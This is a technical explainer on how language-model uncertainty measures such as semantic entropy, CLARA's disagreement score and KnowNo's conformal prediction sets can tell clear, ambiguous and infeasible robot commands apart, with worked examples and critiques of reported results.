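# Using a model's uncertainty to tell clear, ambiguous and infeasible commands apart

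## The three kinds of command and what a model's uncertainty can say about them

Many robots and software agents now use a large language model to turn commands in ordinary language into actions. Users leave details out of their commands and sometimes ask for things the agent can't do. For each command, the agent has to decide whether to carry it out, ask what the user meant, or reply that it can't be done. One line of research tries to make this decision using the model's predictive uncertainty, which is how widely the model spreads its probability, or its repeated answers to the same input, over different outputs. Researchers hope that a wide spread indicates a problem with the command.

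The words of a command don't settle which response is right. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, imagine someone saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. A cooking robot fixed in the kitchen should make coffee. A cleaning robot has nothing useful to offer. A massage robot could help, but it needs to know more before it starts. So the labels describe a relation between a command, a scene and an agent:

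- A command is clear if, in this scene and for this agent, it has an identifiable intended action that the agent can carry out. The agent should act.
- It is ambiguous if the agent could carry it out in several ways that matter to the user, so that more information from the user would settle it. The agent should ask.
- It is infeasible if this agent cannot carry it out in this scene, however the user explains it. The agent should decline, preferably with the reason.

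*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a set of kitchen instructions for testing robots, also treats ambiguity as dependent on the scene. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous when there are several cups and clear when there is only one. For a command to count as ambiguous, a wrong choice must also carry the possibility of undesirable consequences. A command is usually infeasible because the robot lacks a necessary skill or because the command has a false premise, meaning that it assumes something untrue of the scene, such as the presence of an object that isn't there.

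Asking and declining are both forms of abstention, since the agent doesn't execute the command in either case, but confusing them still hurts the user. Asking about an infeasible command makes the user answer a question before the agent refuses anyway, and refusing an ambiguous command leaves undone a task that the agent could have completed after one question.

### Measuring spread

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying these along the way gives the probability of a whole answer. Suppose that a robot's planner, on receiving "bring the mug", puts probability 0.5 on fetching the blue mug and 0.5 on fetching the white one. Shannon entropy condenses such a distribution into one number:

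H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each mug contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 1 bit. It drops to 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0 when one action has probability 1. Four equally likely actions give 2 bits.

Entropy over exact wordings overstates a model's uncertainty, because the model can phrase one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over strings is 1.36 bits, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers gives the entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, which is 0.47 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are 0.94 and 0.33.) To estimate semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers from the model and group those that mean the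 same, using a smaller language model to check whether each answer implies the other. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups. For a robot, the natural grouping is by action, so two differently worded plans that end with the blue mug in the user's hand belong together.

Some commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so probabilities have to be estimated by counting samples. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes how to do this, using the share of samples in each group as that group's probability. With five samples, the entropy is 0 bits if all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 2.32 if all differ. Five samples give only a coarse estimate, though, because a reading with a 10% chance under the model will be missing from all five about 59% of the time.

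Every version measures a model's agreement with itself. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that mainstream uncertainty methods for language models are clustering algorithms, which measure internal consistency rather than correctness. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method catches answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, but it doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

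### Doubt in the command and doubt in the model

Textbooks divide uncertainty into aleatoric, the randomness that no further knowledge removes, and epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge. These terms cause problems when applied to commands. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that the division depends on what one can find out. A coin toss, for example, counts as random until someone measures the coin's physical state. They object to earlier work that classed ambiguity as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, while recommending that it be reduced by asking the user a question. It is clearer to distinguish doubt about what the command means, which the user can remove by explaining what they want, from doubt in the model that remains after such an explanation.

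A subtraction separates the two, at least on paper. Write Y for the action, x for the command and C for a clarification from the user:

I(Y; C | x) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)]

This is the entropy before the clarification minus the average entropy after it. With two mugs on the table the planner starts at 1 bit and ends at 0 whichever mug the user names, so the question is worth 1 bit. Now put a single mug in one of two closed cupboards. The entropy over "open the left one" and "open the right one" is again 1 bit, but no statement of what the user wants will lower it. (The user may happen to know the cupboard. The robot could also just open a door.)

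Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, build a software agent around this subtraction. The agent samples several guesses at the user's goal and computes a distribution over next actions under each guess. If the guesses lead to different actions, it asks the user. If they agree but the next action is still uncertain under each guess, it consults its tools. If both kinds of uncertainty are low, it acts. The agent considers the user's goal first because the right thing to look up may depend on what the user wants. In 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle retail and airline requests, Li and colleagues found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9% concerned the user. An agent that asked the user whenever it was uncertain would therefore ask far too often. The method raised average success on the benchmark to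 28.17%, 4.57 percentage points above the best earlier method, though the small models in the experiment still failed most tasks.

Li and colleagues call the user's side "aleatoric", a usage that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to, so readers have to check which kind of uncertainty each paper means by the term. A more serious problem for the three labels is that declining isn't one of this design's three routes. A lookup may show that a request is impossible, but neither of the two quantities measures impossibility.

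Some ambiguity also never reaches the model's distribution. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, which is all the answers a question admits, from model ambiguity, which is the answers a particular model can produce. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson). A model that has learned about only one of the films gives the same answer every time, so its entropy is low. In the paper's tests, larger models recovered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest stayed well short of the full set. A robot has the same problem when its object detector misses the second of two mugs. The command is ambiguous, but the planner's input contains only one mug, so its output can't reveal the ambiguity.

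### Why one number cannot give three labels

The examples below vary the scene, the wording and the model for the mug request. Their probabilities are invented to show what values entropy can take.

| Scene and command | Model's distribution over actions | Entropy | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mug, "bring the mug" | 0.97 on the mug, 0.03 on a glass | 0.19 bits | Clear |
| Two mugs, "bring me either mug" | 0.5 on each | 1 bit | Clear |
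| Two mugs, "bring the mug" | 0.5 on each | 1 bit | Ambiguous |
| Two mugs, "bring the mug" | 0.97 on the nearer, 0.03 on the other | 0.19 bits | Ambiguous |
| No mug, "bring the mug" | 0.25 each on a glass, a bowl, a jug and a vase | 2 bits | Infeasible |
| No mug, "bring the mug" | 0.97 on a glass, 0.03 on a bowl | 0.19 bits | Infeasible |

All three labels occur at 0.19 bits, so neither one entropy threshold nor two can sort these rows. Entropy measures how many actions share the probability and how evenly, but not whether the user cares which action is chosen or whether any of them would fulfil the command.

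The nearest controlled evidence on how often real models fall in the awkward rows comes from trivia questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, using 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one without the context needed to answer it, so that only a request for clarification counts as correct.

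Uncertainty scores rose when a question had several right answers. If N answers are equally good, each gets probability 1/N, and a score based on the negative logarithm of probability rises to log N even though the model has made no mistake. Scores fell when context was missing. The models picked one reading, repeated it and almost never asked for clarification, so the ambiguous questions scored as less uncertain than questions the models had got wrong. On a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is ideal, semantic entropy's ability to rank good answers above bad ones was 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several valid answers and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

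English trivia is quite different from kitchen work, and most of the models in that test are no longer recent, but a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline. The reluctance to ask also appears in a task closer to taking orders. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines dialogues in which a helper tells a worker which piece to place. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 6.2% of such turns with images and 8.8% with text. GPT-5 asked more often, on 16.7% and 23.8%. With images, GPT-5 aimed its questions fairly well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the recorded worker had placed the wrong piece and 11.1% of the others. With text, the difference was not significant.

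Every trivia question could be answered with enough explanation, so that experiment doesn't settle the last two rows of the table. But Farquhar and colleagues describe a limit that is relevant to those rows. Semantic entropy cannot catch errors that a model makes in the same way every time, such as when a planner always substitutes a glass for a missing mug.

### Hard cases for the definitions

"Bring me something sweet", in a kitchen with biscuits and chocolate, has several acceptable outcomes. Under the definitions here, whether it is clear depends on the user: if they would be equally happy with either, the command is clear and a question about it is needless. Researchers disagree about whether to call such commands ambiguous. Park and colleagues label "cook something delicious for me" ambiguous for a cooking robot. Ivanova and colleagues object that such commands are merely underspecified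 and don't necessarily call for a conversation. In ordinary cooperative speech, they argue, nobody expects a cook to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad, and a person who wants them unwashed should say so. Their dataset avoids the "something sweet" problem by giving every ambiguous task a single intended reading. This makes scoring easier but leaves out commands with several acceptable outcomes, on which entropy is especially likely to mislead.

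The requested object may also be in another room. If someone asks for the scissors and the robot sees none, the command is clear if the scissors are in the next room and within reach, and infeasible if the house has none. The robot can't tell which until it looks. The command isn't ambiguous, because the user's intention was never in doubt. Park and colleagues concede that their system mistakenly treats an object it has not yet seen as an ambiguity and asks the user. This case requires an extra response, looking, but no extra label. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a choice between acting, observing and asking, which should depend on how much effort another observation takes, how likely it is to resolve the doubt, how reversible the action is and what follows from an error.

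A command can seem both ambiguous and infeasible. Suppose there are two cups on the table and the top shelf is beyond the robot's reach. "Put the cup on the top shelf" doesn't specify which cup, but the command is infeasible because the robot couldn't carry it out however the user explained it. A system that settles the user's meaning before checking whether the task is possible would ask an unnecessary question here. Now suppose the command is "bring me the cup" and only one of the two cups is out of reach. The definitions don't quite cover this case, since one reading is feasible and the other isn't. It belongs with the ambiguous commands, because the user's answer determines whether the robot can help. A good question would mention the limit, such as "Only the white cup is within reach. Will that do?"

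Park and colleagues deliberately included commands that an agent can only half carry out, such as "bake buns and repair the desk", and classed them as infeasible. That follows from treating the command as a unit, but it is a poor guide to behaviour when the halves are independent, because the person would presumably still want the feasible half done. An agent could split the command, label each part, and offer to do the feasible part while declining the rest. Splitting makes less sense when one part depends on the other, as in "open the jar and pour out the honey" for a robot that can't open jars. In either case, averaging an uncertainty score over the whole plan is risky, since low uncertainty on several feasible steps can offset high uncertainty on an infeasible one.

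### AUROC and two meanings of calibration

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unclear command gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three clear commands score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and three unclear ones score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the unclear command scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.5 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Farquhar and colleagues report 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. They used the scores to predict wrong answers rather than unclear commands, so the figures don't carry over to robots.

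When Park and colleagues compute AUROC, they pool ambiguous and infeasible commands into one "uncertain" class. An uncertainty score could therefore reach a perfect AUROC of 1 without showing whether to ask or decline. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so an engineer can't use a high AUROC to work out where to put the threshold.

That is one job of calibration, a word with two meanings in this field. In the first sense, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the actions to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. In the second sense, calibrating means setting a threshold from labelled examples. Park and colleagues set theirs at the 80th percentile of the scores of clear commands, so about one clear command in five will score above it if new commands resemble the sample. A model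 that is perfectly calibrated in the first sense can still leave the agent unable to choose, as when it gives each of two mugs 50% and the user wants each half the time. The same 50% could describe a choice between two cupboards, where the robot should look inside rather than ask the user.

### Planners before calibrated uncertainty

The first well-known planners built on large language models had parts of this machinery but no calibration. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested SayCan on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. SayCan gives every skill in a fixed list two scores. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step for the instruction, and a learned value function estimates how likely it is to succeed from the current state. The robot executes the skill with the highest product and repeats until the option "done" scores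 highest. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the executions successful; without the feasibility score, correct plans fell to 67%. Because SayCan always takes the maximum, it chooses between two mugs with equal products without asking, and it still picks the highest-scoring option when every product is low. Ahn and colleagues noted that the system struggled with ambiguous references, such as a request for a drink with caffeine. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, gave the planner reports on whether the last step had worked, descriptions of the scene and replies from people. It could then ask the user a question, or propose another goal when the first proved infeasible, although it sometimes still proposed objects that weren't there. This behaviour came from examples in the prompt, without a measured uncertainty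 or a threshold. Two systems from 2023 added those in different ways. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to keep a set of plausible actions that contains the right one at a chosen rate. CLARA measures disagreement between repeated answers, then asks the model separately about feasibility.

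## CLARA: disagreement between answers, then a question about feasibility

CLARA needs only the text of a model's answers, so it works even with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. Park and colleagues built it in two stages, neither of which requires training. The disagreement score separates clear commands from the rest, and a yes/no question to the same model then divides the rest into ambiguous and infeasible. (Two unrelated systems share the name. One, by Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, asks people how they want a room tidied and generates a picture of the result. The other, by Shukla and colleagues, clarifies questions about cancer genomics data.)

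### From a command to a score

The system starts with a command, a list of the objects in the scene and a pool of example prompts, each pairing a command and a scene with a suitable robot action. For every sample, CLARA draws a random subset of these examples, shuffles the object list and has the model write an action. Park and colleagues call this context sampling. Language models are sensitive to the order of their prompts and tend to favour whatever came last. This is usually a problem, but CLARA uses it to detect unclear commands, since the action should change from prompt to prompt only when the command is unclear. The system takes 15 samples and introduces the command in each with the words "considering the ambiguity of the goal", to make the model take possible ambiguity into account.

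Every answer follows a template, as in robot.pick(red block). CLARA discards the template and keeps the keywords, here "red block". It turns them into vectors with word2vec, an older technique that places words used in similar contexts close together. The uncertainty score is the mean distance between pairs of answers.

In the paper's worked example, the command is "pick a block" and the scene contains a red, a yellow and a blue block. The pool has four examples, such as picking a block coloured like a banana or something that isn't blue. Three samples with different examples return the yellow, the red and the blue block. The distances are 2.5 between yellow and red, 1.7 between yellow and blue, and 2.3 between red and blue, so the score is (2.5 + 1.7 + 2.3) / 3, or about 2.17. (The paper gives 2.1.) For H samples and K keywords per action, the calculation is:

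σ = (1/K) Σₖ [2 / (H(H − 1))] Σ_{i<j} distance(answer i, answer j, on keyword k)

The formula printed in the paper doesn't give this result. It defines A as 2/(H(H − 1)), which would be the right factor, but then multiplies by 2/A, which equals H(H − 1), or 6 for three samples. It also sums over all i and j, so it counts each pair twice. For the block example, it would give 6 × 13 = 78. The worked example shows that Park and colleagues intended to take the mean.

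Averaging over pairs lowers the score because identical answers have distance 0. If 15 samples split evenly between the three blocks, 30 of the 105 pairs are identical and the score falls from 2.17 to 1.55. Averaging over keywords can lower it further. A handover action has two keywords, the object and the recipient. For the command "give the cola to someone", the answers may agree on the cola and vary only in the recipient, which halves the score.

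Distances between words also may not reflect what matters to the user. "Left mug" and "right mug" share a word and might get a small distance even if one of the mugs is dirty. CLARA did handle one such case in a demonstration. The command was to give a can to a person in a black shirt, but two people in the scene were wearing black shirts, so CLARA asked whether the user meant the person on the left or the right.

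### The threshold and the feasibility question

The threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores of clear commands, and it varies by setting. It was 1.24 for a cooking robot and 1.5 in a simulated household. A command that scores below the threshold counts as clear, and the robot carries it out.

If a command scores above the threshold, CLARA adds to the prompt a description of the robot and its possible actions, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the robot can do what the command says. In the block example, the model outputs "Yes, I can pick a block given more information." If a simple parser finds the word "yes" in the output, the command counts as ambiguous, and otherwise as infeasible. For ambiguous commands, the model then completes the phrase "this code is uncertain because" and writes a question for the user. CLARA appends the user's reply to the prompt and computes a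 new score, and this can repeat until the score is low enough.

The threshold is set so that one clear command in five exceeds it, and the second stage can't correct these errors because neither of its two labels is "clear". Each of these commands therefore leads to a needless question to the user, or to a refusal if the model answers "no" to the feasibility question. Whether one in five is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often people give unclear commands, but a threshold set by percentile reflects neither.

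CLARA can also miss infeasible commands, because it asks about feasibility only when the answers disagree. If a planner always substitutes a glass for a missing mug, the score is 0, and the robot fetches the glass without checking whether it can do what the user asked.

Park and colleagues report a failure that comes close to this. A user asked for a coffee with a sleeve for a person in a blue shirt, but the only coffee in the scene was a Starbucks can. The first score, 1.16, was high enough to trigger the feasibility question. The model answered that the task was possible given more information, and asked for details to identify the person. The user replied that only one person was wearing a blue shirt. The score dropped to 0.0, and the robot picked up the can. The user's answer had removed the disagreement, but there was still no coffee with a sleeve. Asking about feasibility first, for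 every command, could catch such cases, but any clear command could then be wrongly judged infeasible.

### The SaGC dataset

To test all three labels, Park and colleagues built a dataset called Situational Awareness for Goal Classification (SaGC). It has 15 scenes, each described by lists of rooms, objects and people, and three types of robot, for cooking, cleaning and massage. The researchers wrote 105 clear goals by hand. They then had GPT-3.5 generate more goals for each label. For infeasible goals, the prompt requested something simple that only this type of robot couldn't do. Four people checked the results and could accept a goal, change its label or discard it. They changed about 10% of the labels. The final set has 1,749 clear, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible goals. (These add up to 5,226, although the paper also gives the total as 5,222.)

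Many of the infeasible goals don't suit the type of robot, such as asking a massage robot for a glass of water. A model can identify these mainly from the type of robot it is controlling. To identify a request for an object that isn't in the scene, it has to compare the request with the object list. The instructions to the checkers covered both kinds of infeasible goal, but the generating prompt favoured goals that don't suit the robot.

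Under the checkers' guidelines, a command was also ambiguous if several answers could apply or if it contained words such as "or" and "any". Under the definition used here, however, "bring me any mug" is clear because the user has said the choice doesn't matter. The difference probably helps CLARA's scores, since a model's answers to such a command may well vary and the resulting question counts as correct in the dataset. Ivanova and colleagues, who count only 636 ambiguous instructions in SaGC, consider the existing text datasets insufficient for comparing uncertainty methods.

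### Results on SaGC

Park and colleagues tested three language models, all from 2023 or earlier. The strongest was text-davinci-003, which they call InstructGPT. The AUROC columns below show how well each score separates clear commands from all others. The accuracy columns show the share of commands correctly labeled as clear, ambiguous or infeasible.

| Model | AUROC, CLARA | AUROC, length-normalised entropy | Accuracy, CLARA | Accuracy, Inner Monologue | Accuracy, modified CLAM |
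|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.710 | not available | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.376 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.725 | 0.736 | 0.447 | 0.368 | 0.362 |

When a model provides its token probabilities, CLARA's score is in practice no better than length-normalised entropy, which is the entropy of those probabilities divided by the length of the answer. CLARA leads by 0.003 on one model and trails by 0.011 on another. Its advantage is clearer on GPT-3.5, which didn't provide the probabilities. The only competing score there was lexical similarity, which compares sampled answers without changing the examples in the prompt. It reached 0.628, against CLARA's 0.710.

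A system that called every command infeasible would have an accuracy of 0.367. Both baselines on LLaMA and modified CLAM on GPT-3.5 scored close to this, so their answers reflected almost nothing about the commands. The CLAM baseline is also weaker than the original method. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) showed a model several trivia questions marked as ambiguous or not, read off the probability it assigned to "True" for a new question, and had it write a clarifying question where needed. Park and colleagues removed the examples and had the model choose directly between three labels. CLARA's lead of 0.178 on InstructGPT is therefore over a plain three-way question, and the original CLAM might have done better.

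The accuracy of 0.710 combines errors from both stages, but a rough estimate can separate them. If the threshold works as intended, about 350 of the 1,749 clear commands exceed it. If the scores of clear and unclear commands also follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.870 implies that about 77% of unclear commands exceed the threshold and the other 790 or so pass as clear. The feasibility question would then have to mislabel about 380 of the commands that reach it to bring overall accuracy to 0.710. Real scores may be distributed quite differently, but the estimate suggests that the largest group of errors could be unclear commands that the robot carries out as if they were clear.

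CLARA did better on commands that a robot can only half fulfil, such as "bake buns and repair the desk". On 216 additional examples of this kind, its accuracy with InstructGPT was 0.87.

Park and colleagues also removed the two additions to the prompts one at a time. On SaGC, the AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.852 without context sampling and to 0.861 without the phrase about ambiguity. (The paper's text gives the second drop as 0.09, but its table shows 0.009.) Removing either one lowered the AUROC more in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks into bowls, from 0.864 to 0.762 without context sampling and to 0.801 without the phrase.

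### A trained classifier as an alternative

Developers who have labelled commands could train a classifier instead. Park and colleagues tried this with BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Its accuracy on the rest of SaGC was 0.521 after training on 300 examples, 0.716 after 500 and 0.926 after 1,000. BERT therefore matched CLARA with about 500 labelled commands and was far more accurate with 1,000.

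The BERT classifier failed on types of robot it had not been trained on. Trained on two types and tested on the third, it scored 0.455 for massage, 0.298 for cleaning and 0.245 for cooking. The average was 0.333, the same as random guessing between three labels. The classifier probably failed because the labels depend on the robot. "Make coffee" is infeasible for both the cleaning and the massage robot, so a classifier trained on those two learns to reject commands that a cooking robot should carry out.

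CLARA needs fewer changes for a new robot, but it does need some. Its prompts for SaGC contained a description of each type of robot and four example tasks written for it, while BERT had seen no examples for the third robot. A fairer test would have given BERT a few labelled commands for that robot. Setting CLARA's threshold also requires a sample of clear commands, and Park and colleagues list this requirement among the method's limitations.

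### Tests with robot arms

The block simulation had 108 clear and 60 ambiguous configurations and no infeasible ones. Park and colleagues allowed one question per task. With InstructGPT, CLARA asked a question for 72% of the ambiguous commands and 27% of the clear ones, and success on ambiguous commands rose from 16.6% to 55.6% after the user's answer. Inner Monologue asked a question for 88% of each kind, so it did not distinguish ambiguous commands from clear ones.

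The other models did worse. With GPT-3.5, CLARA asked questions about half of the ambiguous commands and 32% of the clear ones. Inner Monologue, which asked more often, raised success on ambiguous commands from 12.5% to 61.1%, while CLARA raised it from 20.3% to 44.4%. With LLaMA 30B, CLARA asked about more of the clear commands (39%) than the ambiguous ones (35%). With all three models, CLARA asked about more clear commands than the 20% that the threshold should produce, which may mean that the clear commands in the test differed from those in the calibration sample.

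Park and colleagues also ran 18 configurations, six for each label, with a real arm that handed objects to people. With InstructGPT, CLARA labelled 16 of the 18 correctly (89%), compared with 13 for Inner Monologue and 10 for modified CLAM. With GPT-3.5, CLARA got 12 right and the baselines eight each. CLARA's AUROC was 0.986, against 0.972 for length-normalised entropy. Six clear and 12 unclear commands form 72 pairs, so the difference is equivalent to one more pair ranked correctly. The test shows that the whole sequence, including the questions and replies, works on a physical robot, but 18 configurations are too few to rank the methods with any confidence.

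### Where CLARA fails

Some errors come from the threshold. "Cook something delicious for me", which SaGC labels ambiguous, scored 1.22, just under the cooking robot's threshold of 1.24, so the robot began with the bacon. This is arguably not an error, since the user may have been happy to let the robot choose. The paper's account is also a little puzzling, because the scores of the four steps it lists (0.59, 0.0, 0.82 and 0.0) neither add up to 1.22 nor average 1.22.

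Other errors come from the feasibility question, where the model's answer depends heavily on the wording of the command. The dataset labels "Organize the desk" infeasible for the cleaning robot because the robot can only clean and wipe. The model answered that the robot could do it and invented an action called robot.organize(desk). CLARA therefore labelled the command ambiguous, although no clarification from the user could give the robot the missing skill. The model made a similar mistake for the cooking robot with "Clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana", which Park and colleagues attribute to the familiar cooking words in the command.

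The opposite happened with "Give a massage in the kitchen". The massage robot could have done this after asking who wanted the massage. But its listed action was giving a massage to a person, and the command didn't mention a person, so the model answered "no" and CLARA labelled the command infeasible. A better prompt might fix this example, but a single "yes" or "no" would still have to cover missing skills, missing objects and missing details, and the model may base its answer on any of them.

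Doubt about the world causes a different kind of failure, which Park and colleagues demonstrate in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. When the command was "put a saltshaker in drawer 1", the robot searched the countertops and shelves, found the saltshaker in a cabinet and put it away. Its uncertainty score never exceeded 1.21, below the threshold of 1.5. In a second run, the command was "put something in the drawer 1". The robot rightly asked what to put there, and the user answered "saltshaker", which made the goal the same as in the first run. But at the second countertop the score jumped to 2.14, and the robot asked where the saltshaker was.

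The answers disagreed because there were many places left to search. CLARA has no label for that case and can only act, ask a question or refuse. Park and colleagues suggest that future work distinguish ambiguity in the command from ambiguity in the plan, and a missing object from a missing ability.

CLARA sometimes recognises that a command is ambiguous but doesn't ask about everything that is unclear. For "Give someone something to drink", it asked who should receive the drink but not which drink to bring. It also proposed handing a cola to a person in a blue shirt, although the only people present wore black and white.

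Errors in perception can also make the model wrongly refuse a feasible command. In one real-world test, the object detector missed a Red Bull can, and the model declined to hand it over on the grounds that there wasn't one. The refusal was correct given the object list the model had received.

### Later reuse and retests

The strongest results above are no longer repeatable on the original model. OpenAI announced that text-davinci-003 would cease to be available on January 4, 2024. The closest thing to a retest on newer models comes from Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*. They compared CLARA with their own planner, SG-CoT, which looks up objects and their relations in a structured description of the scene before it decides. The test consisted of 400 simulated tabletop trials, a quarter of them clear. In the others, the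 scene contained a duplicate of the requested object, the object was missing, or the command was vague. These are the shares of correct decisions with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Duplicate object | Missing object | Vague command | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Inner Monologue | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SG-CoT | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

CLARA, which had beaten Inner Monologue on SaGC, scored well below it here. Inner Monologue also did better with Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model, scoring 0.65 overall to CLARA's 0.44. CLARA did best on vague commands, where the problem lies in the wording, and worst on missing objects. One would expect the low score on missing objects if the model often settles on the same substitute.

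The comparison isn't entirely fair to CLARA. Rana and colleagues treat a missing object as a form of ambiguity and count only a question as correct, whereas CLARA should decline if it finds the task infeasible. Their version of CLARA also made about 10 model calls per episode, so it must have used fewer than the original 15 samples if each sample was a separate call. Even so, it needed more than twice as many calls as SG-CoT and more than four times as many as Inner Monologue. At the original 15 samples per step, a long task such as the 13-step saltshaker task would take 195 calls.

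Other researchers have reused parts of CLARA without its uncertainty score. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) adopted the idea of detecting an ambiguous command and generating a question. Its robot combines speech, pointing gestures and a map of the room to find the five most likely objects, then GPT-4o either identifies the right one or asks the user a single question. *CLARA-SaGC-MM*, a code repository by sejong-rcv, generates images for SaGC's scenes so that researchers can use the commands to test planners that take pictures as input.

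Newer models may also give more consistent answers, which would leave CLARA less disagreement to measure. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) had small models from three current families (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B) classify household instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Each model answered ten times per instruction. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. Derner sampled labels rather than actions and didn't vary the examples in the prompt, so context sampling might restore some of the disagreement.

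If it doesn't, CLARA's threshold can drop to 0. This happens when more than 80% of the clear commands in the calibration sample get 15 identical answers, because the threshold is the 80th percentile of their scores. A single deviating answer is then enough to trigger the feasibility question, while an infeasible command with 15 identical answers still goes straight to execution.

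## KnowNo: a set of plausible actions with a statistical guarantee

CLARA's threshold determines how many clear commands lead to a question, but not how often the robot does what the user wanted. With KnowNo, an engineer instead chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and the robot asks for help as often as it must to reach that rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the command "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The user hasn't said which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo keeps every action that is still plausible after calibration. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

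### Scoring letters instead of sentences

KnowNo prompts its planner, a language model, with a list of the objects in the scene, the command and examples from other scenes. The model proposes four different next steps. KnowNo then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five, labels them A to E and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probability the model assigns to each letter is that option's confidence score.

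KnowNo scores each option by the probability of its letter, which is a single token, so the option's length doesn't affect its score. Using the probability of the whole sentence would be simpler, but it would penalise long sentences, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a four-token instruction scores 0.66 and a ten-token one 0.35. The multiple-choice format also avoids the repeated sampling and grouping that semantic entropy needs, provided the four options differ in meaning.

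Ren and colleagues tested the alternative in simulation. The options varied most in length for commands with vague numbers, such as "put some blocks in the green bowl". For these commands, the robot kept 4.06 of the five options on average and asked for help every time when it used sentence probabilities. When it used letters, it kept 2.17 and asked 79% of the time. Correcting the sentence probabilities for length didn't change either figure, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

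### From confidence scores to a prediction set

The system still needs a cut-off, a confidence below which it drops an option. Conformal prediction sets this from N labelled examples that the model hasn't been trained on. Each consists of a scene, a command, the five options and the right answer. For each example, the engineer computes a score:

s = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right answer)

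A low score means the model favoured the right answer. The engineer sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is called q̂. (Textbooks call it the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N quantile of the scores.) For a new command, the prediction set consists of every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

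Suppose there are 19 examples, with these invented scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.49, 0.57, 0.66, 0.78, 0.91

For a target of 85%, the position is ⌈20 × 0.85⌉ = 17. The 17th score is 0.66, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.34. The table applies this cut-off, and those for two other targets, to the microwave command.

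| Option | Confidence | Target 75% (cut-off 0.51) | Target 85% (cut-off 0.34) | Target 95% (cut-off 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.45 | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.10 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Metal bowl beside the microwave | 0.05 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

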